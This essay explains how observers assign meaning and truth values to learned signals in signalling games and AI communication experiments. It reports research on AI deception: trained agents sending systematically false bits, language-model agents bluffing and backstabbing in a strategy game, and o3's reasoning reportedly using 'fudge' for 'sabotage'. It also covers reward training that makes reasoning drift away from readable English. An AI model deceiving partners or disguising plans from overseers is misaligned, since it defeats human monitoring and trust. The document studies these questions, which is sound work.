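# Assigning meaning to learned signals before judging whether they are true

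## What a learned signal is and why it has no truth value of its own

A learned signal is a symbol, a string of symbols or a vector of numbers that one agent sends to another, and that both have learned to use by trial and error, without a predefined meaning. Researchers get artificial agents to produce such signals by giving them a channel, without prescribing what to send over it, and rewarding them for solving a task together. The question of whether a signal is true has no answer until an observer has assigned it a meaning, based on when senders use it and what receivers do when they get it.

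Biologists have the same difficulty with animals. In *The Meaning of Biological Signals*, Artiga, Birch and Martínez use the example of vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Other vervets respond to each call with the right escape. Many scientists find it helpful to say that one of the calls means "eagle", though not all do. Much of the argument over when they are justified in saying so uses David Lewis's signalling game, a small model from the philosophy of language.

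### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis set out the game in his 1969 book *Convention* to help explain how people can share a code without already having a language in which to agree on it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, restate it for agents of any kind. The right action depends on the state of the world. A sender perceives that state but can only produce a signal, while a receiver can act but perceives only the signal. The sender's rule gives the probability of each signal in each state, and the receiver's rule gives the probability of each action in response to each signal. Together, the two rules determine the probability of each action in each state. Both agents receive a payoff that depends on the state and the action.

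Lewis's example is the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see which way the British army is coming. Paul Revere cannot, but he can rouse the defence. The sexton is to hang one lantern in the tower if the British come by land and two if they come by sea. Suppose the probability of land is 0.6 and that of sea is 0.4, and both men get a payoff of 1 when Revere defends the right place and 0 when he does not. If both keep to the code, each gets 1 every time, and neither could gain by changing only his own rule. Game theorists call such a pair of rules a Nash equilibrium. This one is a separating equilibrium because each state has its own signal.

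The game also has worse equilibria. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern whatever he sees. Revere learns nothing from it, so he does best to ignore the tower and defend the road every night, for an average payoff of 0.6. Because Revere ignores the tower, the sexton gains nothing by changing his rule.

Lewis assumed rational players who knew a good deal about each other. In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped that assumption and showed that natural selection can produce the same codes in organisms with little or no psychology. Planer and Godfrey-Smith list four processes that can stabilise a code: natural selection, reinforcement learning, imitation of the successful, and rational choice. Only rational choice requires agents who think about each other, so the model fits bacteria and neural networks as well as people.

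### Swapping the two signals

In the Boston story, one lantern means "land" because the two men agreed that it would. Without that agreement, the pair could have arrived at its rules by practice, using signals we can call A and B. We can then swap A and B in both rules at once.

| State | Signal before | Action before | Payoffs before | Signal after | Action after | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
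| Land | A | defend road | 1, 1 | B | defend road | 1, 1 |
| Sea | B | defend shore | 1, 1 | A | defend shore | 1, 1 |

Every state still leads to the same action and the same payoff. This also holds when the code has errors. If the sexton always sends A for land but mistakenly sends A for sea one time in ten, the expected payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 both before and after the exchange. If only the sexton makes the exchange, the payoff falls to 0.04, because Revere then goes to the right place only when the sexton makes a mistake. The agents need their two rules to match, but it doesn't matter which symbol they use for which state.

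The general argument takes one line. The expected payoff of either agent is

U = Σ P(s) · σ(m | s) · ρ(a | m) · u(s, a),

summed over all states s, signals m and actions a, where P is the prior probability of the state, σ the sender's rule, ρ the receiver's rule and u the agent's payoff. The signal m occurs only as a link between σ and ρ. Rename the signals in both rules and the same terms come up in a different order, with the same sum. So nothing in the symbol A, and nothing in the payoffs, makes A mean "land".

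The argument depends on the assumption that u does not contain m, so neither sending a signal nor the choice of signal directly affects payoffs. Economists call this cheap talk. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (Dassiou and Glycopantis, 2011) analyses a game without this assumption, in which a helper gestures to guide a driver into a parking space. The driver earns 1 for steering the right way. The helper earns 1 only if the driver steers the right way *and* the gesture was the "correct" one, left for left. A swapped code is still an equilibrium. The driver does the opposite of every gesture and parks correctly, earning 1, but the helper earns 0. Dassiou and Glycopantis describe the helper as punished for lying. He can lie in this game because its payoffs pair gestures with states before play begins. Agents who learn to signal without such a pairing in their payoffs have no preset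 meanings to violate.

The number of equivalent codes grows rapidly with vocabulary size. Dassiou and Glycopantis count m!/(m − n)! ways to give each of n states its own signal when m signals are available. That makes two for the lanterns and 970,200 for three states and a hundred symbols, and under cheap talk all of them yield the same payoff. Internal structure does not single out one code either. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes an experiment in which the agents' string for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where 5261 went with food, 2250 with baked food and 5211 with pizzas. This code has a hierarchy, but swapping 5261 with any other number throughout both agents' rules would leave the hierarchy intact. If the signals are vectors, one can likewise rotate every vector as it leaves the sender and rotate it back before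 the receiver processes it.

### How artificial agents acquire their rules

The simplest learning process needs no neural network. In a model by the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett, the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls labeled with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls labeled with actions. Each agent draws a ball from the relevant urn and sends the signal or takes the action written on it. After a success, each returns its ball and adds another of the same kind.

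The sexton and Revere start with one ball of each kind in every urn. The British come by land, the sexton draws A, Revere draws "road", and the defence succeeds. This raises both the chance of A given land and the chance of "road" given A from 1/2 to 2/3. If the sexton had drawn B instead, B would have got the head start. Because the urns start even, the two codes are equally likely to become established, and early luck decides which one does.

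Neural networks learn from the same kind of reward, but in a more complicated way. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) had two networks play a variant of Lewis's game with photographs of 463 everyday concepts, such as cats and apples. In each round, both networks receive a pair of images, and only the sender is told which is the target. The sender emits one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver, which gets the images in random order, uses the symbol to pick one. Both networks score 1 if the receiver picks the target and 0 otherwise. The REINFORCE update rule then adjusts the connection weights to make rewarded choices more probable. The procedure never compares the symbol itself with a right answer.

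After training, the pairs picked the target in 99 or 100 per cent of test games, but their vocabularies were very different. Given 100 symbols, a sender of one design used 58 and a sender of another design used 2.

The other main method trains the sender with gradients instead of reward alone. A network normally learns by back-propagation. The training program works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error (the gradient), then adjusts the weights accordingly. If the signal is a continuous vector, this calculation can run from the receiver's error back through the channel and into the sender. The DIAL system, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues built in 2016, works this way. Lazaridou and Baroni remark that it turns the two agents into a single large network, with the channel as one more layer. Discrete symbols block the gradient, so researchers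 either use reward alone or replace the symbols with continuous approximations during training. A gradient carries more information than a score of 0 or 1, but it too concerns the task. The training program moves the vector towards whatever reduces the receiver's error, and the data contain no record of what the vector should mean.

### Truth conditions, assigned meaning and truth rate

The truth conditions of a sentence or signal are the circumstances in which it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis used them to define a language L as a function that assigns a set of possible worlds to each sentence, and a sentence is "true in L" if the actual world belongs to its set. There are infinitely many such functions, most of them languages that nobody speaks, and the same sentence can be true in one and false in another.

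Scaled down to a signalling game, the possible worlds become the states. The assigned meaning of a signal is the set of states in which an observer counts it as true, and a codebook is a list that pairs every signal with its assigned meaning. Two states allow four sets, so two signals allow sixteen codebooks, among them some useless ones, such as the book in which both signals are true whatever happens. The truth rate is the share of sent signals whose assigned meaning holds in the state in which the sender sent them. With C(m) for the set that codebook C assigns to signal m, it is

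T = Σ P(s) · σ(m | s), summed over the pairs in which s belongs to C(m).

In a finite record, the truth rate is the number of rounds in which the state belonged to the signal's set, divided by the number of rounds. The formula does not include the receiver's rule, so receivers can affect the truth rate of a given set of messages only through the choice of C.

The definition rests on two assumptions. The first is that each signal is about the state of the round in which it is sent, so "danger" means "danger here, now". Planer and Godfrey-Smith agree that simple alarm calls usually work that way, but point out that a call could in principle mean danger this time next week if receivers had some way of interpreting it so. The second assumption is that every signal is a report. Artiga and colleagues note that a signal may instead instruct the receiver to do something. One lantern could equally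 mean "defend the road!", which is neither true nor false, and the sexton and Revere would behave the same way under either reading.

### Carrying information, being true, being honest

A signal carries information about the state if receiving it changes the probabilities of the states, and Skyrms measures a signal's content by these changes. In the original code, one lantern raises the probability of an approach by land from 0.6 to 1. In the swapped code, it lowers that probability to 0, and Revere is exactly as well informed. The calculation uses only the sender's rule and the prior probabilities, not a codebook.

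How often signals are true therefore doesn't determine how much information they carry. If the sexton and Revere use the swapped code while an observer keeps the original codebook, every signal is false by that codebook, yet each one identifies the state perfectly and the defence never fails. If the sexton instead hangs one lantern every night, his signals give no information, yet 60 per cent of them are true by the same codebook.

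Honesty depends on what the sender believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines truthfulness and honesty for an AI system that answers questions about the value of some variable Y. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the most probable value of Y according to the system's model of the world, given what the system observes. In the paper's example, a football referee must call offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When the linesmen err and he repeats their call, his call is honest but false. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so when they correctly report an onside goal, he rules it offside. His call is also honest but false, this time because his model of the world is wrong, even though his information is correct. Under the same definitions, a referee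 who makes a call he disbelieves is truthful but dishonest if the call happens to be right.

Truthfulness and honesty coincide under conditions that Friedl and colleagues spell out. The agent's observations must single out a most probable value that is almost always the true one, and the agent must be capable enough to have an accurate model of its environment. The sexton who simply sees the army meets the observational condition, which is why the basic Lewis game gives little occasion to tell the two apart. (Lewis's own vocabulary invites confusion here: by "truthful in L" he means that a speaker *tries* to avoid sentences not true in L, and that is much nearer to honesty in the sense of 2026.)

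All of this assumes that the question and answer already have meanings. Friedl and colleagues list among their limitations the assumption that questions refer unambiguously to a variable in a language that developers and agent share. That assumption fails for a learned signal, which has no counterpart to "the answer is y" until a codebook supplies one. The counterpart may be a set of states rather than a single value, in which case the definition of honesty must also change, because a sender can think "land or no attack" more likely than not while "sea" remains its single most probable state. Barrett's urns can emit signals that are true or false under a codebook, but it would be odd to call an urn honest, because an urn has no beliefs. Whether a trained network has beliefs to report is disputed, and Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that no theory of belief is generally accepted.

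### A record without a codebook

A truth rate depends on both a record of behaviour and a codebook, and an observer gets only the record by watching. The sloppy sexton's signals are 96 per cent true if A means "land" and B means "sea", but the same signals are 4 per cent true if those meanings are swapped. Some codebooks still fit the agents' behaviour far better than others, and Lewis asked of human languages what makes a population users of one language out of the infinitely many possible. But judging fit requires a criterion, and the exchange of A and B showed that the payoffs alone do not supply one.

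Even the record depends on a choice, because somebody has to decide how to describe each state. Philosophers call this the partition problem, and Artiga and colleagues mention it as a standing objection to theories that derive meaning from information alone. The problem arose in practice when Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni repeated the photograph game in 2018 and then tested the trained networks on blobs of random noise. Lazaridou and Baroni report that the networks communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs, so their symbols probably carried comparisons of shallow visual properties, such as which image was brighter in some region. An observer who had logged the states as "dog" and "car" would have recorded distinctions that the sender was not drawing.

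A codebook can come from four sources. First, the experimenter can stipulate it before the first round, in the instructions or, as in the parking game, in the rewards. Second, an observer can infer it from senders' use, so that a signal means the state or states in which senders transmit it. Lewis's 1969 theory stressed senders' use, with its convention of truthfulness among speakers. Third, an observer can infer it from receivers' responses, so that a signal means the state or states in which the receiver's usual action would be right, provided that the receiver's behaviour depends on the signal at all (positive listening). Fourth, the codebook can rest on both senders' use and receivers' responses, as in Lewis's revised theory of 1975, which added trust to truthfulness. Schwarz's *Language Use Without Trust* questions the reasons for that change. Speaks's *Lewis on conventions and meaning*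 (2008) adapts the revised theory into a definition, on which a sentence means p in a population if, among other conditions, those who utter it ordinarily believe p and those who hear it ordinarily come to believe p.

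## Meanings fixed in advance by the experimenter

An experimenter who writes the codebook before the first round doesn't have to infer one, and a program can calculate the truth rate directly. But agents who learn by trial and error never see the codebook and may settle on a different code. The percentage the program calculates would then measure how far their code departs from the experimenter's instead.

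### Truthfulness as copying

In *Truthful Self-Play* (ICLR 2023), Ohsawa trained groups of agents whose interests partly conflict. At each step, every agent receives a partial observation and updates its internal state, a vector of 64 numbers in a neural network with memory. It sends the other agents messages of the same size, combines the messages it receives with its own state, and acts. Ohsawa calls a message truthful if it equals the sender's internal state before it hears from the others, and measures truthfulness as the fraction of steps on which this happens.

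Under this codebook, each vector means "my internal state is this vector". The standard is therefore closer to honesty than to truth about the world, since an agent that misperceives its surroundings and copies its mistaken state into its message still passes. But a sender that used a rotated code would score zero, even if its receivers understood it perfectly. A sender that withheld its state would also fail, and IC3Net, the network design Ohsawa used for the main results, has a gate for hiding information.

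Ohsawa wanted to reward truthful messages without giving the training program access to the true state of the world. The method starts from a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting what she really believes. Under the logarithmic rule, she scores log p if she gave probability p to what then happens. If she thinks rain has an 80 per cent chance, her expected score for reporting a probability p of rain is 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. But somebody has to observe whether it rained to calculate her score. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser avoided this requirement with peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it predicts another participant's report. Ohsawa replaces the other participant's report with the other agent's action.

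1. The agents observe, exchange messages, act and collect their ordinary rewards.
2. For each pair of agents i and j, the program feeds i's message into the action policy, which all agents share, as though the message were an internal state. It looks up the probability that the policy then gives to the action j actually took. The logarithm of that probability is i's score, ℓ(i, j) = log π(a_j | z_i).
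3. The program subtracts from each score the average score for the same action. The adjusted scores sum to zero, so they move reward between agents without changing the total.
4. The program updates the network using both the ordinary rewards and the adjusted scores, with a weight β on the scores.

Ohsawa calls the scores "imaginary" rewards and stores them as the imaginary part of a complex number, which keeps them separate from the ordinary rewards until the last step. With two agents, the first receives half of ℓ(1, 2) − ℓ(2, 1). If the policy gives probability 0.8 to agent 2's action given agent 1's message, but only 0.2 to agent 1's action given agent 2's message, agent 1 gains ½(log 0.8 − log 0.2), about 0.69, and agent 2 loses the same amount.

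Ohsawa argues that copying maximises the expected score. The loss from sending z when the internal state is h equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities that the policy derives from z and from h. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same. That doesn't quite establish Ohsawa's conclusion that z must then equal h, because different vectors of 64 numbers can lead to the same probabilities for only five actions.

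The second training step matters most for the question of meaning. The program feeds the message into a slot made for internal states, so it already treats the message as a copy of one. A rotated vector would usually produce the wrong action probabilities and a low score. The reward therefore teaches the agents the stipulated code, and successful training is no evidence that they were using that code before.

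Ohsawa tested the method on several games. In one, three predators search a 5 × 5 grid for prey, each seeing only its own cell. Each predator loses 0.05 per step and receives 1/m on reaching the prey, where m is the number of predators that have reached it. A predator that has found the prey receives less when others join it, so it has a reason to mislead them. Over three runs, IC3Net scored −1.03 ± 0.06 with ordinary self-play and −0.69 ± 0.14 with the added reward. With five predators on a 10 × 10 grid, the scores were −2.44 ± 0.18 and −2.34 ± 0.21, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Ohsawa also plotted truthfulness during training with three predators and concluded from the curve that the method elicits truthful information.

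These networks were small by 2026 standards, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The truthfulness curve rises when the agents copy their states more often. A low value under ordinary self-play could mean that the predators mislead each other, stay silent, or use another code.

### A one-bit game with three truth rates

Ohsawa's appendix contains a game small enough to work through by hand. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each of two agents sees it with probability λ and otherwise sees nothing. Each sends the other one bit, and then both guess the state. If both guess right, each gets c, a number between 0 and 1. If only one guesses right, that agent gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both guess wrong, each gets 0.

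An agent that has seen the state guesses correctly regardless of the message, so a message affects the outcome only when its receiver has seen nothing. The sender is informed and the receiver uninformed with probability λ(1 − λ). If the receiver follows the bit, the sender earns c for a correct bit and 1 for a wrong one. Sending correct bits instead of wrong ones therefore changes the sender's expected payoff by λ(1 − λ)(c − 1), which is negative. Self-play pushes the informed sender towards always sending the opposite of what it saw, while an uninformed sender sends a random bit. Ohsawa describes this result as "always sending false information".

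If λ = 0.5, the sender knows the state and sends the opposite bit in 50 of 100 messages. In the other 50, it sends a random bit, which matches the state 25 times on average.

| Assigned meaning of the bit 1 (the bit 0 likewise) | True when the sender is informed | True when the sender is uninformed | Truth rate at λ = 0.5 | Truth rate for any λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I observed 1" | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0 |
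| "The state is 1" | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25% | (1 − λ)/2 |
| "The state is 0" | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 75% | (1 + λ)/2 |

Ohsawa does not give these rates. They follow by arithmetic from the sender's rule.

The zero in the top row comes partly from the codebook. An uninformed sender has observed neither 0 nor 1, so no bit it sends can be a copy. Even a sender that passed on everything it saw would reach only 50 per cent. Ohsawa's description of the game includes a third signal for "nothing observed", but in the derivation the sender can choose only between the two bits. The signals and the states happen to have the same names, which is the only reason the middle row may look like the natural reading.

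The sender's rule looks like lying because of how the receiver responds. When an uninformed receiver gets the bit 1 at λ = 0.5, the state is 0 with probability 0.75. A receiver that knew the sender's rule would therefore guess 0, while one that took the bit at face value would guess 1 and be right one time in four. With c = 0.5, an uninformed receiver that follows the bit loses about 0.44 per round on average, and one that does the opposite earns about 0.31.

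Ohsawa is wrong to call the lying outcome a Nash equilibrium, because the receiver could gain by reversing the bit. The derivation works only because it holds the receiver's response fixed. Once receivers start doing the opposite of what the bit indicates, an informed sender does better by sending the correct bit, since the receiver will then guess wrong. That gives receivers a reason to follow the bit again. The process can settle only where the bit is unrelated to the state, and there an uninformed receiver can do no better than toss a coin. The "lie" benefits the sender only while receivers follow the bit. If they learned to reverse it and the sender did not react, the sender's rule would be a somewhat noisy code with its two symbols swapped.

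Ohsawa's remedy for this game transfers a penalty β from the sender to the receiver whenever the receiver's guess differs from the bit it was sent. An uninformed receiver that follows a wrong bit guesses that bit, so the sender is not penalized. An informed receiver guesses correctly regardless of the bit, so a sender that sent a wrong bit is penalized. Both agents are informed with probability λ², so sending correct bits is the better strategy if βλ² exceeds λ(1 − λ)(1 − c). For λ = c = 0.5, that requires β above 0.5. The two agents' total expected reward then rises from about 0.31 to about 0.81.

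The penalty also determines the code by ruling out the swapped one. If both agents reversed every bit, an informed sender's bit would always differ from the other agent's guess, and either agent could reduce its penalties by switching to literal bits. The rules of the modified game therefore determine what the bits mean, as the rules did for the helper in the parking game.

### Negotiating with offers and with arbitrary symbols

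The contrast between a channel with a given meaning and one without is sharper in an experiment that had both. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network had its own values for the items, which the other could not see. They took turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns first, neither earned anything.

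An agent uses the proposal channel to send the number of each item it wants to keep, and this proposal binds it if the other agent accepts. It uses what Cao and colleagues call the linguistic channel to send a string of symbols that does not bind it. They point out that agents could lie on the linguistic channel, because the string doesn't have to match the agent's proposal.

The rules define what a proposal means, but a proposal is an offer, so it is neither true nor false. The proposal (3, 4, 0) means that, if it is accepted, the proposer gets three peppers, four cherries and no strawberries. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, a self-interested agent opened with (3, 4, 4), asking for four strawberries when there was only one. The offer was invalid rather than false, and under the rules both agents earn zero if the other accepts it. To call an offer a lie about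 what the agent values, an observer would need a separate codebook that pairs offers with values.

Self-interested agents used the proposal channel well. The first agent's average reward was 0.24 below the value of its opening demand, which suggests compromise, and the middle half of games reached between 81 and 95 per cent of the best possible joint reward. With only the linguistic channel, agents averaged 75 per cent, no better than the 77 per cent they achieved with no communication at all, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economic theory of cheap talk, according to which communication fails when interests diverge. The one-bit game gives a small example of why. Agents rewarded for the *sum* of both payoffs learned to use the symbols and reached 99 per cent, compared with 95 per cent without communication.

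Stipulating a meaning for those symbols would have been misleading. In one game between these cooperative agents, the pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, and the first agent sent a string of six 3s on both of its turns. If the experimenters had decided beforehand that the first three symbols give the quantities the sender wants, both strings would count as false, since the agent's hidden proposals were (0, 5, 1) and (0, 5, 0). But in these pairs, only the second agents transmitted information through their strings. Cao and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers that recovered the second agents' values from the transcripts.

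A single codebook also would not have worked for every pair. In a community where five agents took turns with the same partner, how often one pair used each two-symbol sequence correlated only weakly with how often another pair did (from −0.23 to 0.27).

Even the proposal channel came to carry more than its official meaning. Cooperative agents that had only this channel, and a guaranteed ten turns, did better than agents with no communication. Cao and colleagues suggest that the agents were gradually turning proposals into a code for their hidden values, much as bridge players use bids to describe their cards. The rules still fixed what would happen when an agent accepted a proposal, but an observer who knew only the rules would have missed what the proposals communicated.

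### Language models that announce their plans

Agents built on language models write English rather than arbitrary symbols, so an experimenter can use the ordinary meanings of words as the codebook. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, did this in a game with 20 agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Each agent builds up industry and military force, and can attack its neighbours to take their industry. The agents also draw on a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses. On each turn an agent can declare whether it will attack on the next turn, and whom. The experimenters counted a declaration as a lie if the agent's next action did not match it.

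| Declaration | Next action | Label | Counted as a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | Honest peace | No |
| Attack on agent 1 | Attack on agent 1 | Honest threat | No |
| Attack on agent 1 | No attack | Bluff | Yes |
| Attack on agent 1 | Attack on agent 2 | Diversion | Yes |
| No attack | Attack on agent 1 | Backstab | Yes |

Across about 18,700 declarations, the lie rate was 44 per cent when the prompt gave no permission to lie and 65 per cent when it did. Permission doubled diversions from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations. Backstabs stayed between roughly 0.4 and 2 per cent, so bluffs must make up the rest of the lies, a quarter to a third of all declarations. The overall lie rate stayed about the same when agents were shown a record of how truthful their neighbours had been.

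Because the declarations are in English, it is clear who "agent 1" is, but not what kind of statement a declaration is. If it reports the agent's present intention, it can be true when made and still go unfulfilled. Before acting, the agent sees its neighbours' current forces and their declarations. An agent that calls off an attack because its target has armed has changed its mind, but is counted as bluffing. An agent that misstates its plan and then happens to do what it declared is counted as honest. The 44 per cent is therefore a rate of unkept declarations, and it is uncertain how many were deliberate lies. This ambiguity arises because Bhandary and colleagues chose a behavioural test to avoid relying on the models' reasoning traces.

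The rise to 65 per cent is better evidence of deliberate misdirection, because the prompts differed only in the permission. But most of the rise depends on one detail of the codebook. If a declared attack counted as true whenever *some* attack followed, diversions would count as true statements, and the lie rates would be 27 per cent without permission and 31 per cent with it. The stricter reading is more natural because the agents named their targets, but a summary that reported only the total would hide how much the result depends on requiring the attack to match the named target.

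One reason to use ordinary English as the codebook here is that the agents acted on prompts and were not trained during the games, so no reward was changing how the model used words.

### When training changes what words mean

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), the method behind much of the recent progress in reasoning models. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and it receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend directly on the words of the reasoning, just as the payoffs in a cheap-talk game don't depend directly on the signal. If a model used "cost" to mean something else throughout its reasoning and still reached the right answers, its reward would be the same.

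Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model's output. They prove that this kind of training sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed collection of texts does. They also prove that for any cap on drift, some looser cap permits a higher maximum reward. Neither proof shows how much drift occurs in practice. The result about caps can hold even if the reasoning text doesn't change, because under this definition a model also drifts when it becomes more certain of its answers than human writers are.

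Sullivan and Koller found evidence of actual drift when they trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on mathematical word problems, with five runs of each training method per model. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and had three other language models predict the trained model's answer from the fragments, without seeing the question. With Llama and Gemma, these other models could follow the reasoning less well after reward training than after imitation training, even when the two versions solved about equally many problems. With Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had given an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model discovers new behaviour, and is slight when training only brings out what the model could already do.

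Llama and Gemma models communicated less well across reward-trained runs than across imitation-trained runs. The runs began from the same model and used the same problems, so each seems to have drifted differently. An observer who worked out the vocabulary of one run could not safely assume that it applied to another.

Sullivan and Koller tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on a single set of problems. Their test measures how well readers can follow a text as a whole, and clumsy phrasing may make a text harder to follow, as may changed meanings. As evidence of changed meanings in particular, they give examples, such as a Llama model that confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The model may have given a word a new reference or made an ordinary mistake in English, and the example alone doesn't show which.

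OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is a clearer case. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Schoen and colleagues that o3's reasoning consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage". A substitution this consistent is hard to explain as an error. An observer who read "fudge" in its ordinary sense would always understate what the model was planning.

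### When an experimenter may stipulate the meaning

Fixing meanings in advance is safest when the experimenter has also written the agents' rules. In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) programmed agents that talk to each other about how honest each agent is. Each agent has a fixed probability of speaking honestly. When it lies, it sends a slightly altered version of what it thinks the receiver already believes, which makes the lie harder to detect. Most agents also have a 10 per cent chance of visibly "blushing" when they lie.

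The programmers decided how agents produce and interpret messages, so there is no alternative set of meanings to consider. An honest statement in this simulation can still be false, because the speaker may be misinformed. The drawback of this design is that the programmers also set the rate of lying, so the simulation can show how lies affect reputations but not whether agents would start lying on their own.

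An experimenter can also justifiably fix a signal's meaning in advance when the payoffs tie signals to states or outcomes, as in the parking game, Ohsawa's modified one-bit game and the proposal channel. This justifies only the meaning that the payoffs enforce. A signal can also acquire a second meaning, as the cooperative negotiators' reuse of proposals shows.

For language models, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a word has its ordinary meaning, and an experimenter can test that assumption. Schoenegger and colleagues propose such a test for pairs of agents. For each event in a series, both agents say that a term applies, that it does not apply, or neither. The experimenter counts how often one says yes where the other says no, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true rate of contradiction. The pair may rely on the term only if that limit is below a chosen threshold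 and both agents gave definite verdicts often enough. With a threshold of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires 52 events with definite verdicts from both agents, even if the two never contradict each other.

They tried the test on two versions of a small language model, deliberately trained to apply content-moderation labels differently. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Restricting the models to those two terms reduced disagreement from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent. In a separate simulation, they changed one agent's use of a term after it had passed. Disagreement on the approved terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent until a repeat test removed the term. An experimenter who stipulates English meanings before training would likewise have to check them again afterwards.

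Agreement between two agents does not show that either uses a word in its ordinary sense, since both might call spam "benign". To check a codebook whose meanings were fixed in advance, the experimenter would have to replace one agent's judgements with human ones. The test also assumes that agents use a term the same way when questioned as they do while working. o3's private use of "fudge" gives some reason to doubt this.

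The experimenter cannot even run this test on agents that learn arbitrary signals from scratch. Ohsawa's one-bit senders and Cao and colleagues' negotiators cannot answer whether the bit 1 or a string of 3s applies to an event. If no payoff ties their signals to states, a codebook written in advance is a guess about a code that does not yet exist, and only a record of what the agents later do can support or refute it.

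## Meaning read from when senders use a signal

An observer who has a record but no codebook can list the states in which senders use each signal. Suppose vervets give a certain call mostly when a leopard is near, but occasionally when there is none. The obvious reading of the call is "leopard". The calls given without a leopard may be false, or they may be evidence that the call never meant just "leopard". An observer who relies only on senders' use needs a rule for deciding between these explanations.

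### Informational content

Brian Skyrms put this approach into mathematical form in his 2010 book *Signals*. He compares the probability of each state given the signal, P(s | m), with the probability of that state in general, P(s). The informational content of signal m is a vector with one entry for each state:

log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

The entry is positive if the state is more probable given m than in general, negative if it is less probable, and zero if m makes no difference. Skyrms describes signals as moving probabilities, but Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) point out in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that this does not imply that the signal causally influences the state. The leopard was there before the call, and the probability of a leopard given the call simply differs from its probability in general.

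Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014) illustrates the formula with four states: an eagle, a leopard, a snake, or none of these. Suppose all four are equally likely, and that of every 100 uses of one call, 60 occur with an eagle and 40 with a leopard.

| State | P(s) | P(s given the call) | Ratio | Entry in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.25 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.26 |
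| Leopard | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| Snake | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| None of these | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

(The logarithm of zero is undefined, but minus infinity is the limit as the ratio approaches zero.) Skyrms also measures the quantity of information in a signal by averaging the entries, weighted by each state's probability given the signal. Here that is 0.6 × 1.26 + 0.4 × 0.68, or about 1.03 bits. A call that vervets used in only one of the four states would carry 2 bits.

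A list of numbers cannot be true or false, so Skyrms needs a further step to get a proposition. He takes a signal to mean that the actual state is one of those without a minus infinity, so this call means "eagle or leopard". This is the excluded-states reading, in which the assigned meaning C(m) is the set of all states s for which P(s | m) > 0. For Skyrms, a proposition is therefore a special case of informational content that appears when a signal rules something out. The philosopher Fred Dretske had proposed a stricter theory in 1981, in which a signal has content only if it raises the probability of some condition to one.

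Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, doubts that the vector should record changes, because a receiver who learns how probable each state now is doesn't also need to know how far the probabilities moved. He suggests listing the new probabilities instead, here 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and Shea and colleagues do so. But a signal that changes nothing still gets a list, so they stipulate that such a signal has no informational content. The list of changes and the list of new probabilities mark the same states as impossible, so they lead to the same excluded-states reading. They can give different readings when an observer tries to allow for error, because the most probable state given a signal need not be one that the signal makes more probable.

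### Why no signal can be false on the excluded-states reading

Birch shows that Skyrms's step from numbers to propositions leaves no possibility of falsehood.

1. A signal's meaning excludes a state only if that state has probability zero given the signal.
2. Skyrms takes these probabilities to be frequencies in the population. A state therefore has probability zero given the signal only if senders never use the signal in that state.
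3. A use of the signal is false only if it occurs in a state that the signal's meaning excludes.
4. A false use would therefore have to occur in a state in which senders never use the signal, and that is impossible.

The argument assumes nothing about the particular signal or state, so it applies to every signal in every game. The truth-rate formula gives the same result. On this reading, C(m) contains every state in which senders transmit m, so every sender's truth rate is 100 per cent.

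Two objections to the second premise give Skyrms little help. An observer who works from a finite record computes the probabilities by counting, so a single use in a state makes its probability positive. The first objection is that an event of probability zero can still happen in an infinite population. The second is Birch's own doubt about equating probabilities with frequencies in a finite population.

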